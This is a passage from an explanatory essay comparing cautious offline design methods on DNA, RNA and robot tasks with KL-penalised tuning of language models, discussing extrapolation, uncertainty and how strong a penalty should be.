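On the DNA task, caution slightly lowered the score with the full training set but raised it from 0.58 to 0.94 with only the worst half of that set. There are only 65,536 sequences of eight letters, and the full training set contains about half of them, so the search never has to go far from a measured sequence. When the predictor learns only from poor sequences, it has to extrapolate much further.

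The small loss with the full training set is uncertain, since COMs scored slightly higher than gradient ascent on the same task in Yang and colleagues' table. Caution lowered scores much more in three RNA design tasks that Dao, Tran and colleagues also tested. Gradient ascent scored about 0.5 on each, while COMs scored between 0.14 and 0.21.

On Ant, caution helped at every level of data quality, but its lead shrank from 0.59 to 0.23 as the data got worse, because gradient ascent did better with poor designs than with the full set, for reasons that are unclear. Evidently, how badly a predictor extrapolates depends on the task as well as on the quality of its data.

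### What carries over to language models

Kim and colleagues suggest using conservative methods from offline design to train language models. The formulas carry over easily, since both fields use the same penalised objectives, but the right amount of caution may be quite different.

The reference model used in tuning a language model was trained on an enormous amount of text and usually produces sensible answers, so staying close to it has some value even when the surrogate is poor. A generator fitted to a few thousand designs is a much weaker reference. In Trabucco and colleagues' tests, the median design from CbAS was worse than the best known design on six of seven tasks.

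Uncertainty about an option should count against it when no more tests are possible, but in its favour when they are. Suppose a predictor rates option C at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and option D at 6 with a standard deviation of 5. A cautious rule subtracts one standard deviation from each rating and chooses C, which scores 1.9 to D's 1. A rule for choosing the next experiment adds one standard deviation instead and tests D, which scores 11 to C's 2.1. Kim and colleagues describe offline design as active learning with zero rounds of new data. Language-model developers can usually buy more labels, so a method built for offline design may be too cautious for them.

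Design teams can also test a batch and keep only the best. In the four-response example, the KL-penalised policy with β = 1 has an average true value of 0.10, because it returns D 16% of the time. But a batch of ten outputs has a 97% chance of including at least one C, which a real test would identify. The batch also has an 82% chance of including D, so if D really were worth 6, testing would usually find this out. A chatbot normally sends its first answer straight to the user, so its average quality matters more and it needs a stronger penalty.

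Value errors spread less in ordinary RLHF than in offline reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the reward model scores complete answers that the current policy has just written, so training doesn't have to estimate the value of one untried action from the estimated value of another. This advantage disappears if a model learns long tasks from a fixed log.

The last difference is whether the goal lies inside the data. A language model rarely has to leave the range of its reference to write a clear summary. It might have to for a hard mathematics problem that the reference would solve only once in a million attempts. A tight KL budget could then rule out the solution, just as it could rule out a better molecule. Developers who can check answers reliably often drop the penalty for such problems, and a design team with an accurate simulator could do the same.
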